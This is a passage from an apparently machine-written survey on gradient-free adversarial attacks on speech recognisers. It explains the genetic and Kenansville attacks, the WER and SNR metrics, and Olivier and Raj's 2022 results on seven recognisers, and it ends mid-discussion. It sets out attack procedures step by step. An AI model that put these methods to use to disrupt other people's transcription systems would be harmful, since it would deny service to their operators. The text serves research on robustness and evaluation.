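# Gradient-free attacks on modern speech recognisers: how weak they have become, and why

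## Speech recognisers, adversarial audio and how damage is measured

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken audio into text. The model that does this is called a speech recogniser, and voice assistants, conference transcription and telephone surveillance all depend on one. An adversarial attack makes a speech recogniser output different words by deliberately changing the audio. The change, called a perturbation, is small enough that a listener still understands the original words.

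Modern recognisers are neural networks, and most attacks on them exploit the way such networks learn. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, by following a gradient, which is the set of derivatives that show how a small change in each weight would alter the error. An attacker who has the weights can compute the same kind of derivative for the audio and change every sample of the recording in the direction that increases the error. Gradient-free attacks don't use derivatives. Some repeatedly submit altered audio to the recogniser and keep the changes that work, while others only process the signal by a fixed rule. Gradient-free attacks seem to have become weaker. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran a gradient-free search against seven recognisers, and the newer models lost less accuracy than the older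 recurrent ones.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, commonly 16,000 per second of speech. Many recognisers first convert it into a spectrogram, which gives the energy in each frequency band for each short slice of time. The network then must match a long sequence of slices to a much shorter sequence of letters. The audio doesn't mark where each letter begins, and people talk at different speeds, so a fixed number of slices per letter would not work.

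Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) has the network output one symbol per slice, from an alphabet that includes a special blank. Decoding, the step that produces the final text, merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "c c blank a t t" becomes "cat". The blank also protects genuine double letters. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, gives the example of "hello", which would collapse into "helo" without a blank between the two l's. Many different symbol sequences collapse to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

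$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A} \prod_{t} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

X is the audio, Y the text, A any symbol sequence that collapses to Y, and $a_t$ A's symbol in slice t. The product makes the strong assumption that, given the audio, the symbol in one slice does not depend on the symbols in the others. If a speaker says "triple A", both "triple A" and "AAA" are good transcripts, but a CTC network cannot make the second letter depend on the first letter it output. A separate language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is, partly compensates for this.

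Attention decoding drops the assumption that, given the audio, each output character is independent of the others. An encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, each summarising a stretch of sound, and a decoder writes the transcript one character or word fragment at a time. At each step, the decoder compares its current state with all the vectors, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. It uses that average and the text so far to compute probabilities for the next character or fragment, so one wrong character can cause errors in the ones that follow.

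### Four kinds of recogniser

DeepSpeech2 is the classic recurrent model and a standard target in the early attack literature. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained it at Baidu with CTC on 11,940 hours of labelled English. It passes spectrograms through convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every moment, then through recurrent layers, which step through the audio in order and carry a state from one slice to the next. The best English version had 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) and seven recurrent layers, each running forwards and backwards in time. On the "clean" test set of LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, its word error rate was 5.33%, against 5.83% for paid human transcribers. The humans did better on noisy speech recorded in buses, cafes and streets, with an error rate of 11.84% against the model's 21.79%.

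Encoder-decoder models with attention go back to *Listen, Attend and Spell* by Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), which joined a recurrent "listener" to a recurrent "speller" and trained the two together. Both parts used LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which have gates that control what the running state keeps. Later models often use transformer layers instead, which have no running state and let every position draw directly on every other through attention. Either type of layer can be used with either CTC or attention decoding, and Olivier and Raj tested all four combinations. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) credits transformer encoders with a revival of CTC.

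The main novelty of *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) was its training. The model first learns from unlabelled speech, a step called self-supervised pre-training. Convolutional layers reduce the raw waveform, rather than a spectrogram, to one vector about every 20 milliseconds. Pre-training hides roughly half of these vectors from a transformer, which must tell the correct speech unit for each hidden moment from 100 decoys taken from the same utterance. Fine-tuning then adds an output layer for letters and trains the model with CTC on labelled speech. The base model has 95 million parameters and the large one 317 million. After pre-training on 53,200 hours, the large model needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech, plus a language model at decoding, to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on the clean LibriSpeech test. With 960 transcribed hours it reached 1.8%.

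OpenAI's Whisper again uses labelled data, but far more of it and with looser standards. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. The supervision is "weak" because, as *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains, nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate, although the OpenAI team filtered them, partly to remove text that other recognisers had produced. Whisper is an encoder-decoder transformer with attention decoding, in sizes from 39 million to 1,550 million parameters, and it works on new kinds of recording without fine-tuning. The team wanted to avoid a known weakness of narrow training. Recognisers that are trained on LibriSpeech and match a human on it make about twice as many errors as a human on other collections. "Robust" in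 the paper's title refers to accents, microphones and background noise, not to audio that somebody has altered on purpose.

### The perturbation and the attacker's goal

If x is the original waveform and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. An attack can produce δ by deleting part of the signal as well as by adding noise. The attacker keeps δ small and has one of two further aims.

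An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser outputs any wrong text. In practice the attacker looks for the δ, within some size limit ε, that maximises the recogniser's loss on the true transcript y (the loss is the number that training tries to reduce):

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

A targeted attack must produce a text t of the attacker's choosing, so the attacker minimises the loss on t instead, usually with a penalty on the size of δ. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech this way, with full access to the model. They chose ten false transcripts for each of 100 recordings and made the model output every one exactly. Later papers sometimes name the model as DeepSpeech2, its successor.

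An untargeted attack only has to garble the transcript, which is enough for someone who wants to keep a telephone call out of an automated surveillance system. Olivier and Raj accordingly describe the aim as denial of service. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, because a transcript that reads "test sentense" does little for an adversary, and that is true for someone who wants a voice assistant to unlock a door. Two gradient-free attacks appear often in the evidence on newer recognisers, the genetic attack and the Kenansville attack. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) list both as untargeted in *DistriBlock*, so the small effects that researchers report for them come from a task that is easier than forcing a chosen transcript.

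### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the target model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), which covers the related field of speaker verification, treats white-box results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. That bound depends on the level of access rather than on any particular algorithm, so a white-box attack may fail simply because it is a poor attack.

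An attacker with black-box access cannot see the model's weights. With score access, each query (one submission of audio to the target) returns probabilities or a loss, so the attacker can tell that a change helped slightly even when the transcript stayed the same. With transcript-only access, the attacker sees only the final text, and most small alterations give no information because they leave that text unchanged. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a recent shift in research towards attacks that work under this restriction.

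An attacker may also be unable to query the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) assumes an adversary who never uses the target while preparing the attack but has full access to a public model, called the surrogate. The attacker makes a perturbation on the surrogate and relies on transfer, meaning that the same perturbation also works against the target.

An attack can be black-box without being gradient-free, because "black-box" describes what the attacker knows about the target, not how the attack works. An attacker without the target's weights can still follow the gradients of a surrogate model instead of searching blindly. Much of the dispute over what weak gradient-free attacks prove depends on this distinction.

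### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of damage is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A scoring program aligns the recogniser's output with the true transcript using as few edits as possible. It then counts the substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) words and divides their total by the number of words spoken (N). If a speaker says "please lock the front door now" and the recogniser returns "please look the door now right", then "look" has been substituted for "lock", "front" has been deleted and "right" has been inserted. That makes three errors in six spoken words, an error rate of 50%.

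WER can exceed 100%, because insertions add to the numerator while N stays fixed. If somebody says "stop now" and the output is "the top of the snow", two substitutions and three insertions over two spoken words give a WER of 250%. In experiments, Olivier and Raj recorded 121% for an LSTM recogniser under a perturbation made on another model that shares its encoder.

A high WER means success for an untargeted attack. Researchers often score targeted attacks against the attacker's chosen sentence instead of the correct transcript, so a low WER means success, and zero means the recogniser produced that sentence exactly. The same table can include both kinds of figure, even though they have opposite meanings.

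Recognisers also make mistakes on unaltered audio, so a fairer measure of an attack is the WER rise, which is WER under attack minus WER on the original recordings, in percentage points. A recogniser that goes from 4% to 16% has a rise of 12 points, although its error rate has quadrupled. The subtraction also removes some of the noise in WER. Radford and colleagues point out that WER counts harmless formatting differences as errors, and on several test sets they cut it by up to half by standardising the text before scoring.

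The rise in WER is an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are spread across recordings. A 12-point rise might mean about one extra wrong word in eight in every recording, or that one recording in eight is ruined and the rest are intact. WER also counts a lost "the" the same as a lost "not".

### How loud is the perturbation?

Any recogniser fails if the noise is loud enough, so a WER under attack means little without the size of the perturbation. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses that size in decibels:

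$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The norm ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, a measure of the overall size of a signal. Turning the formula round gives ‖δ‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20). At 20 dB the divisor is 10, so the perturbation is one tenth the size of the speech. At 30 dB it is about 3%, and at 40 dB it is 1%. Higher means quieter. (The definition that Olivier and Raj print has the 20 inside the logarithm, evidently a slip, since the limit they apply to perturbations is the standard one.)

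Olivier and Raj take an SNR of 20 dB as roughly the level at which noise does not yet disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible. They call both thresholds approximate, with good reason. Loudness does not grow in proportion to physical intensity; Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) report in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, that intensity must increase eightfold to double perceived loudness. Loud speech also masks faint sounds at nearby frequencies, and some attacks shape the perturbation to stay under that masking threshold. A hiss that is inaudible beneath a vowel may be obvious in a pause, but SNR is a single number for the whole clip.

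Figures from different papers may not be comparable. Carlini and Wagner report perturbations that are on average 31 dB quieter than the speech, which they liken to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Their figure compares the highest peaks of the two signals, whereas signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares their overall power.

### What a small rise leaves open

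If a gradient-free attack at 20 dB raises a recogniser's WER by only ten points, this shows only that one algorithm did modest damage with a certain number of queries and a certain limit on loudness. Calling the recogniser secure is a claim about every attack that a person with the same access could mount, including attacks through a surrogate and unpublished ones. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) makes the point that a lack of published attacks does not imply a lack of exploitable weaknesses. Security in practice is just as unsettled, since Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, report a 98% success rate with a method that uses no gradients from the target. Whether the older gradient-free attacks get weak results because of the recognisers or mainly because of the attacks themselves depends on how those attacks search.

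## How gradient-free attacks work and what they first achieved

The genetic attack starts with a group of altered clips, keeps those that come closest to fooling the recogniser, mixes them, adds a little more noise and repeats the process. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) used it in *Did you hear that?* because they thought nobody could efficiently compute a gradient through a step common in recognisers of the time. That step converted audio into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the spectrogram modelled on human hearing. Carlini and Wagner managed to compute the gradient in the same month, but the genetic attack stayed useful because it doesn't need the model's weights. Olivier and Raj add that it is also useful against defences that leave a model's gradients computable but uninformative.

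### One generation, step by step

Each sample of the waveform acts as a gene, so a one-second clip usually has 16,000 genes. The program repeats the following cycle, and each pass is one generation.

1. The program copies the original clip many times and adds different random noise to each copy. These copies are the population. Alzantot and colleagues changed only the 8 lowest of the 16 bits that store each sample, and only in some samples, which keeps every change below 1% of the largest value a sample can take.
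2. It submits every copy to the recogniser and computes a fitness from the output. For a word classifier, the fitness is the probability of the attacker's chosen word. For a full recogniser, it comes from the loss on the chosen text in a targeted attack and on the true transcript in an untargeted one.
3. It draws pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter copies.
4. It makes a child from each pair by crossover, taking roughly half of the samples from one parent and half from the other.
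5. It mutates the children by adding fresh random noise to a few of their samples.
6. It clips each child to the allowed size. If no sample may move by more than ε, a change of 1.3ε becomes ε.

In step 3, a copy with fitness $s_i$ becomes a parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where T, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the best copies. The children then replace the old population. The cycle ends when the best copy fools the model or when the program reaches its limit on generations.

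After the first step, all new noise comes from mutation. Crossover can combine useful noise from two parents. If one parent's noise disturbs the first word and the other's disturbs the third, a child may carry some of both. Each member of each generation requires one query, so 100 copies and 3,000 generations require 300,000 queries for a single clip.

### Ten words to choose from

The first model attacked was a small convolutional network that spotted keywords in one-second clips. It chose among ten words, such as "yes", "no", "up" and "down", from Speech Commands, a public collection of single spoken words. It classified unaltered clips correctly 90% of the time. It returned a probability for every word, so the attacker had score access.

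Alzantot and colleagues took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to turn every clip into each of the other nine words, making 4,500 attempts of at most 500 generations each. They succeeded in 87% of attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. When any wrong word would do, they succeeded every time. They also asked 23 people to label 1,500 of the successful clips. The listeners heard the original word in 89% of cases, the attacker's word in 0.6% and some other word in 9.4%. The study did not report how often the same people misheard unaltered clips, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors.

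The result seems reliable for this model. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) describes a re-run with the same limit of 500 generations, in which the model gave the original word for only 128 of 1,800 altered clips. It was less clear whether the attack would work on larger recognisers. Alzantot and colleagues left open whether it would work on full sentences, and a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), warned that it might not work well on newer systems.

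### From single words to phrases

Four months later, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, tried the genetic attack on Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a recogniser that can output text of any length. They used 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech, and gave each one a random two-word target such as "hello world". According to their slides of the same title, the attack used a population of 100 copies and drew the parents from the best ten.

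They used the CTC loss on the target as the fitness. An attacker can compute this loss only with score access, meaning access to the probabilities that the network outputs for each slice of audio. They were motivated by a stricter scenario, in which a commercial service returns only text.

They changed the basic algorithm in two ways. The first change, which they call momentum mutation, adjusts the probability p that a sample receives new noise:

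$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{|s_{\text{now}} - s_{\text{before}}|}$$

Here α and β are constants, and the two s terms are the best fitness in the current and previous generations. When the search stalls, the difference between them shrinks, so the fraction grows and more samples receive noise. Small changes that have no effect alone may then accumulate before selection removes them. In the slides' example, the transcript of a recording of "and you know it" first shrank to "e now", as if the clip were turning into silence, and then grew through "elorld" and "heloworld" to "hello world".

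The second change took effect once the transcript was within two characters of the target, because random noise was then more likely to spoil it than to finish it. Instead, the program altered one audio sample at a time and measured how much the loss changed, which gives an estimate of the gradient from queries alone. A complete estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, so the program tested only 100 randomly chosen samples per generation.

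After at most 3,000 generations, 35% of the clips produced the target exactly. The rest were often close, and the average transcript was 2.3 characters away from its target. Taori and colleagues also report a similarity of 89.25%, but they divided the number of wrong characters by the length of the original transcript, which was usually longer than the target. For an 11-character target such as "hello world", 2.3 errors would give a similarity of about 79%. The slides include the even more generous remark that the algorithm "could almost always reach the target".

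The setting also favoured the attacker. DeepSpeech normally uses a beam search, which follows 500 candidate transcripts and makes decoding more robust. Like Carlini and Wagner before them, Taori and colleagues switched it to greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each slice of audio. Taori and colleagues' gradient-free attack still succeeded only about a third of the time with two-word targets, while Carlini and Wagner had used gradients to reach a 100% success rate on the same recogniser with whole sentences as targets.

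### Working from the transcript alone

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, removed the need for probabilities. They attacked DeepSpeech and Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, and used only the text that each one returned. (They called the attack by Taori and colleagues "grey-box" at best, because it needs the network's output layer and its loss function.)

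Their program gave each altered clip two scores. One was the distance between its MFCCs and those of the original, which should stay small. The other was the edit distance between the two transcripts, the number of edits that turn one into the other, which an untargeted attack should make large. The program ranked clips by dominance instead of adding the scores together. One clip dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores, so a clip with very little noise and a few errors can survive alongside a noisier clip with many errors.

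The search began with 100 noisy copies of each recording and ran for at most 50 generations, keeping the best 30 clips each time. Crossover averaged the parents' waveforms in three proportions instead of swapping samples between them. Each sample had a 0.5% chance of mutating, which meant about 160 mutated samples in a two-second clip. The attack probably made several thousand queries per clip, far fewer than the attack on DeepSpeech by Taori and colleagues could use.

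Khare and colleagues report that the attack raised word error rates by up to 980%. This figure comes from DeepSpeech, whose "WER" rose from 0.5 on the original clips to 5.4 on the altered ones. These scores are almost certainly wrong words per clip rather than ordinary error rates, which would be 50% and 540%. Khare and colleagues also describe the scores as the number of words by which a transcript misses its target, and they expect a score of five or six for two unrelated sentences. The clips had about five words, so DeepSpeech went from getting roughly one word in ten wrong to getting nearly all of them wrong. Kaldi went from 1.0 wrong words per clip to 4.7.

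In the targeted version, DeepSpeech's output ended up an average of 1.5 words from the target according to the paper's table, or 1.0 according to its text. When Khare and colleagues ran the method of Taori and colleagues on the same clips and targets, the output ended up 5.0 words away, which is hardly any progress. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that run used much quieter noise than Taori and colleagues had allowed.

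### How loud the early perturbations were

None of the three genetic attacks reported a signal-to-noise ratio. Two of them reported the correlation ρ between the original and the altered waveform, and figures such as 0.98 sound reassuring. If the added noise is uncorrelated with the speech, though, the correlation fixes the SNR:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

| Attack | Reported correlation | Approximate SNR |
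|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, with gradients | 0.999 | 27 dB |
| Taori and colleagues' method, re-run by Khare and colleagues | 0.99 | 17 dB |
| Khare and colleagues, untargeted, DeepSpeech | 0.98 | 14 dB |
| Khare and colleagues, untargeted, Kaldi | 0.97 | 12 dB |
| Taori and colleagues | 0.946 | 9 dB |

The conversion is rough, because the inputs are rounded averages and Khare and colleagues do not define their coefficient exactly. The first row suggests that it is fairly accurate, since Carlini and Wagner's own figure, which compares peaks, was 31 dB. By this conversion, the noise in all the genetic results is louder than the 20 dB limit that Olivier and Raj treat as acceptable. At 9 dB, the perturbation is about a third as large as the speech. Taori and colleagues filtered their noise to lie mostly above 7 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive, so it may have been less obtrusive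 than that number implies.

Khare and colleagues' success is harder to interpret because the noise they added was loud, and they include no control with plain random noise at the same level. DeepSpeech got an average of 3.6 words wrong on clips made against Kaldi, even though that search had never queried DeepSpeech, so much of the damage did not depend on fitting the noise to one recogniser. In a listening test, 27 participants also made mistakes, averaging 1.5 wrong words per altered clip, three times as many as DeepSpeech made on the originals. Khare and colleagues took this as evidence that listeners noticed no significant difference, but they do not say how the same people did on unaltered clips. Participants did no better than chance at telling altered clips from originals, though 27% reported ticks in the background.

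### Deleting the weakest parts of the signal

The Kenansville attack removes parts of the speech signal and adds no noise. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed it for a dissident who wants to keep phone calls out of automated surveillance and can query the recogniser at most a few times. The name comes from a recogniser that transcribed an altered "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. They hypothesised that recognisers rely on components of speech that people do not need. If so, an attacker could delete those components and ruin the transcript while keeping the speech intelligible to people.

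To find the components, the attack first takes the recording apart. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a clip of N samples as a sum of N waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the clip:

$$f_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

The size of $f_k$ is the strength of wave k. The program sets every coefficient whose size is below a threshold to zero and runs the transform backwards, which gives a playable clip without its weakest waves. A second version of the attack uses singular spectrum analysis, which splits the signal into patterns derived from the recording itself instead of a fixed set of waves. It ranks the patterns by how much of the signal each one accounts for and discards the lowest. A pattern can mix several frequencies, so deleting it doesn't necessarily remove any of them completely.

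The perturbation is the deleted part of the signal. In the Fourier version, its loudness can be calculated from the coefficients, because the energy of a clip is proportional to the sum of their squared magnitudes. If the deleted waves held a share r of the energy, the SNR is $-10\log_{10} r$ dB. Deleting waves that together hold 1% of the energy gives an SNR of 20 dB.

The program must still choose the threshold. If it is too low, the recogniser still gets the words right, and if it is too high, nobody can understand the clip. The program uses binary search to find the lowest threshold that makes the transcript wrong. It tries the middle of the range, then moves up if the transcript is still correct and down if it is wrong, halving the range with each query. Fourteen halvings are enough to search the 16,000 components of a one-second clip, and Abdullah and colleagues set the maximum at 15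 queries. The attacker needs to see only the transcript, because each query just tests whether it is correct.

Abdullah and colleagues contrast this with genetic attacks, which they say need hundreds of thousands of queries and days of computing for one clip. That number of queries fits Taori and colleagues' attack on DeepSpeech, but the description does not fit the paper they cite, by Alzantot and colleagues, whose attack took a median of 37 seconds. The Kenansville attack needs few queries and little computing because it tunes only one number, so it can adapt to a recogniser only by finding how much deletion that recogniser tolerates.

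### What the Kenansville tests found

The main test used recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, each spoken on its own. Abdullah and colleagues attacked five recognisers: Google's standard model, Google's model for phone calls, Facebook's Wit, Mozilla's version of the first DeepSpeech, and CMU Sphinx, an older system that makes little use of deep learning. Every recogniser got fewer words right as the deletions grew. Both versions of the attack eventually made every recogniser mistranscribe at least 85% of the words while the audio remained comprehensible by the researchers' standard.

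That standard was the average distortion introduced by GSM, the speech compression used in second-generation mobile phones. Abdullah and colleagues measured distortion as mean squared error, the average squared change per sample. This number depends on the recording's loudness, so converting it to an SNR requires knowing the level of the speech. The word "eventually" also matters, because enough deletion will break any recogniser, and recognisers differ in how much it takes.

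By that measure, Google's phone model resisted both versions better than its standard model did. Google had trained it on call audio, and Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the noisy data worked as a rudimentary form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples. They tested adversarial training itself on small models that recognise ten keywords. Training on audio with the weak components removed made these models less sensitive to the attack, but their accuracy on normal clips fell from 85% to 78.6% with the mildest deletions and to 37.8% with the harshest. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from such a simple experiment. The older Sphinx resisted both versions better than the neural DeepSpeech did, so newer technology was not in itself a protection.

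A second set of tests used 240 recordings from TIMIT, a standard collection of phonetically varied sentences, with 24 speakers reading ten sentences each. Abdullah and colleagues altered only one phoneme (a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "beet") at a time. A phoneme lasted 31 milliseconds on average. The Fourier version of the attack broke vowels most easily.

Damaging one sound often caused errors in the words after it too, since many recognisers rely on the text they have already produced. To measure this effect, the researchers deleted half of the components of one phoneme and compared the transcripts before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Wit scored 0.36 and the first DeepSpeech 0.4, while DeepSpeech2 scored 0.7 and Google's standard model 0.78. In an extreme case, Wit's transcript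 of "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" became "nope". The two DeepSpeech models share much of their recurrent design, so the gap between them shows that recurrent layers alone did not determine how much a transcript changed. Abdullah and colleagues think the difference may come from the input features, since their DeepSpeech used MFCCs and their DeepSpeech2 used spectrograms with convolutional layers.

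### Do recognisers need what people do not?

The best support for the hypothesis is a control experiment. Abdullah and colleagues added white noise to 100 single-word recordings, and Google's recogniser got only 35% of them wrong. The noisy recordings scored just 1.06 for sound quality on a telephone-industry scale from 1 (bad) to 5. Deleting weak components caused far more transcription errors and reduced quality much less, so the attack does not work merely by making speech noisy.

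Their comparison of each DeepSpeech2 layer's activity on original and altered words suggests the same conclusion. The convolutional layers changed the most. The change was smaller in the recurrent layers, presumably because neighbouring moments in the audio helped to correct it, but enough remained to alter the output.

The other half of the hypothesis, that people can do without the deleted parts, has weaker support. In an online study, 61 participants transcribed a phone conversation in which the attack had altered some passages. Their accuracy was 98% on the unaltered passages and 90% on the altered ones. Abdullah and colleagues report no statistically significant difference, because the p-value of 0.024 was above the strict threshold of 0.01 that they had set in advance. The difference would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. People evidently cope with the deletions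 much better than the recognisers did, but the deletions may well reduce their accuracy too.

A dissident who cannot query the surveillance system must prepare the audio on another recogniser and rely on the attack transferring. Abdullah and colleagues put the chance of success at 42% or more if that recogniser is Google's phone model, the hardest one to fool. In the 2019 version of the paper, that figure is an estimate. They counted how many of the altered clips had at least as much distortion as the target recogniser needed on average, but did not play the clips to it. In the version published in 2021, they nevertheless present the method as the first "zero query" attack.

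### Easy targets and generous scoring

Most of the high success rates came from tasks that are much easier than disrupting the transcript of ordinary speech. The keyword model of Alzantot and colleagues had ten possible answers, and its output showed after every query how close the attacker's word was to being chosen. A recogniser like DeepSpeech outputs up to 50 symbols per second, and a targeted attack has to make all of them collapse into the right text. It is therefore unsurprising that the success rate fell from 87% in the first experiment to 35% in the second, even though Taori and colleagues allowed six times as many generations.

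The isolated words in the Kenansville test were also easy to attack because they had no context. In a sentence, a damaged word that is only half recognised can often be inferred from the words around it. Context can also help the attacker, as the spreading errors in the TIMIT sentences show, but the loss there varied widely between recognisers.

The way researchers count success matters as much as the task. Suppose that under attack a recogniser gets each word wrong with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in a ten-word sentence is then

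$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

For the same attack on the same recogniser, a researcher who counts every imperfect transcript as a success will report a 65% success rate, while one who measures WER will report 10%. The two figures are the same for single words, so an 85% success rate on isolated words is a poor guide to the WER on sentences. The lenient rule has persisted in later work on query-based attacks. In *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, Biolková and Nguyen (2022) count any changed transcript as a success in their main experiments, though they also test the effect of requiring a minimum WER.

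Chosen examples can mislead in the same way, because a few selected sentences cannot show how common such failures are. For example, on their project page, Abdullah and colleagues show "don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" being transcribed as "don't ask me cherimoya drag attack", a WER of 70%.

Olivier and Raj used both attacks to compare recognisers. They judged that forcing a full English sentence with the genetic attack would be considerably harder than forcing one of ten words, so "to keep some amount of attack success" they made the attack untargeted and used the loss on the true transcript as the fitness. They ran the Kenansville attack at fixed SNRs on clean audiobook recordings, and found their results hard to compare with those of 2019 because both the distortion measure and the speech were different. The examples that Abdullah and colleagues had released sounded worse than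 the audiobooks even before the attack. Olivier and Raj suspect that Kenansville works best on recordings that a recogniser already finds difficult.

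## The same attacks on newer recognisers: the measured rise in word error rate

At the Interspeech conference in 2022, Olivier and Raj reported that the genetic attack made seven recognisers get roughly 7 to 20 more words wrong in every hundred at an SNR of about 20 dB. They complained that most papers on attacks still tested DeepSpeech2 or a few similar baselines, so nobody could tell how newer designs compared. In their tests, the Kenansville attack did even less damage unless it deleted so much of the signal that a listener would easily notice.

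### Seven models, 100 clips

Olivier and Raj took all seven trained models from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit. Four of them come from two encoder-decoder recognisers, one with LSTM layers and one with transformer layers. Each recogniser had been trained with two objectives at once, CTC on the encoder's output and next-symbol prediction in the decoder, so they could test it whole, with attention decoding, and then test the encoder alone with CTC. The other three models are versions of wav2vec 2.0: a base model trained on 100 hours of transcribed speech, and a base model and a large model each trained on 960 hours.

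All seven models were trained and tested on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, so none was tested on an unfamiliar kind of recording. None had a separate language model that might have corrected misrecognised words.

Olivier and Raj ran an untargeted version of the genetic attack for 2,000 generations, four times the limit that Alzantot and colleagues had set for single words. They capped how far any audio sample could move, choosing the cap to give an average SNR of 20 dB. The cap was the same for every clip, so quiet clips had a lower SNR than loud ones. The search was too slow for the full test set of 2,620 clips, so they ran it on 100.

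The first two columns of figures are Olivier and Raj's results from 2022, in percent. The last two follow from them.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | WER under genetic attack | WER rise (points) | Attacked ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02 | 25.49 | 20.5 | 5.1 |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.15 | 24.27 | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11 | 21.6 | 17.5 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.88 | 20.63 | 14.8 | 3.5 |
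| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27 | 13.19 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53 | 16.63 | 13.1 | 4.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85 | 11.08 | 8.2 | 3.9 |

Olivier and Raj report that the attack raised word error rates by 8 to 20 points, but the smallest rise in their table is 6.9. Even the most affected model still transcribed about three in four words correctly. Someone using the attack to hide a phone call from a keyword search would gain little, because most of the keywords would still be transcribed correctly. Olivier and Raj were not surprised by the weak result, because the attack's first target had been so easy.

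The table doesn't include DeepSpeech2. The recurrent models in the table are LSTM recognisers from the same toolkit as the other models, so the comparison shows how the designs differ but not how much the genetic attack has weakened since 2018. The results of Khare and colleagues on the first DeepSpeech can't show this either, because they used a different algorithm and louder noise.

### Points or ratios

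The ranking of the models depends on whether the increase in word error rate is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The error rate of the base wav2vec 2.0 model with 960 hours rose by 13.1 points, compared with 18.1 for the LSTM with CTC, but it multiplied by 4.7, compared with 3.9 for the LSTM. The transformer encoder-decoder was the worst affected by ratio, while an LSTM was the worst affected in points. The three wav2vec 2.0 models had the smallest rises in points but are spread through the ranking by ratio.

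The ratio of attacked to clean WER makes accurate models look more vulnerable. Suppose an attack ruins one in ten of the words that any recogniser would otherwise get right. A model that starts at a WER of 2% ends at about 12%, six times its clean rate, while one that starts at 10% ends at 19%, not quite double. The attack was equally effective on both, so the ratio mostly reflects their clean accuracy.

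Dividing the rise by the share of words that were right to begin with removes this effect. The result roughly estimates the share of correctly recognised words that the attack spoiled, though WER also counts insertions. The estimate runs from 7% for the wav2vec 2.0 model with 100 hours to 22% for the LSTM encoder-decoder, and it puts the seven models in the same order as the rise in percentage points. All the clean error rates are low, so there was little room for the two measures to differ.

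The WER rise is therefore the better guide to what the attack did. For a caller who wants to defeat transcription, the more useful measure is the attacked WER itself, which was lower for every wav2vec 2.0 model than for any of the other four models. The ratio matters most to someone who corrects transcripts. With the 960-hour base model, that person would face nearly five times the usual number of mistakes, even though the model still compared well with an LSTM.

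### How much could be chance

LibriSpeech clips average about 20 words, so 100 of them contain about 2,000. If each word were an independent trial, an error rate of 25% over 2,000 words would have a standard error of about one percentage point. Words in a clip are not independent. A mumbled or noisy clip can lose many words while its neighbour loses none, and one wrong word can cause another. The usual correction is

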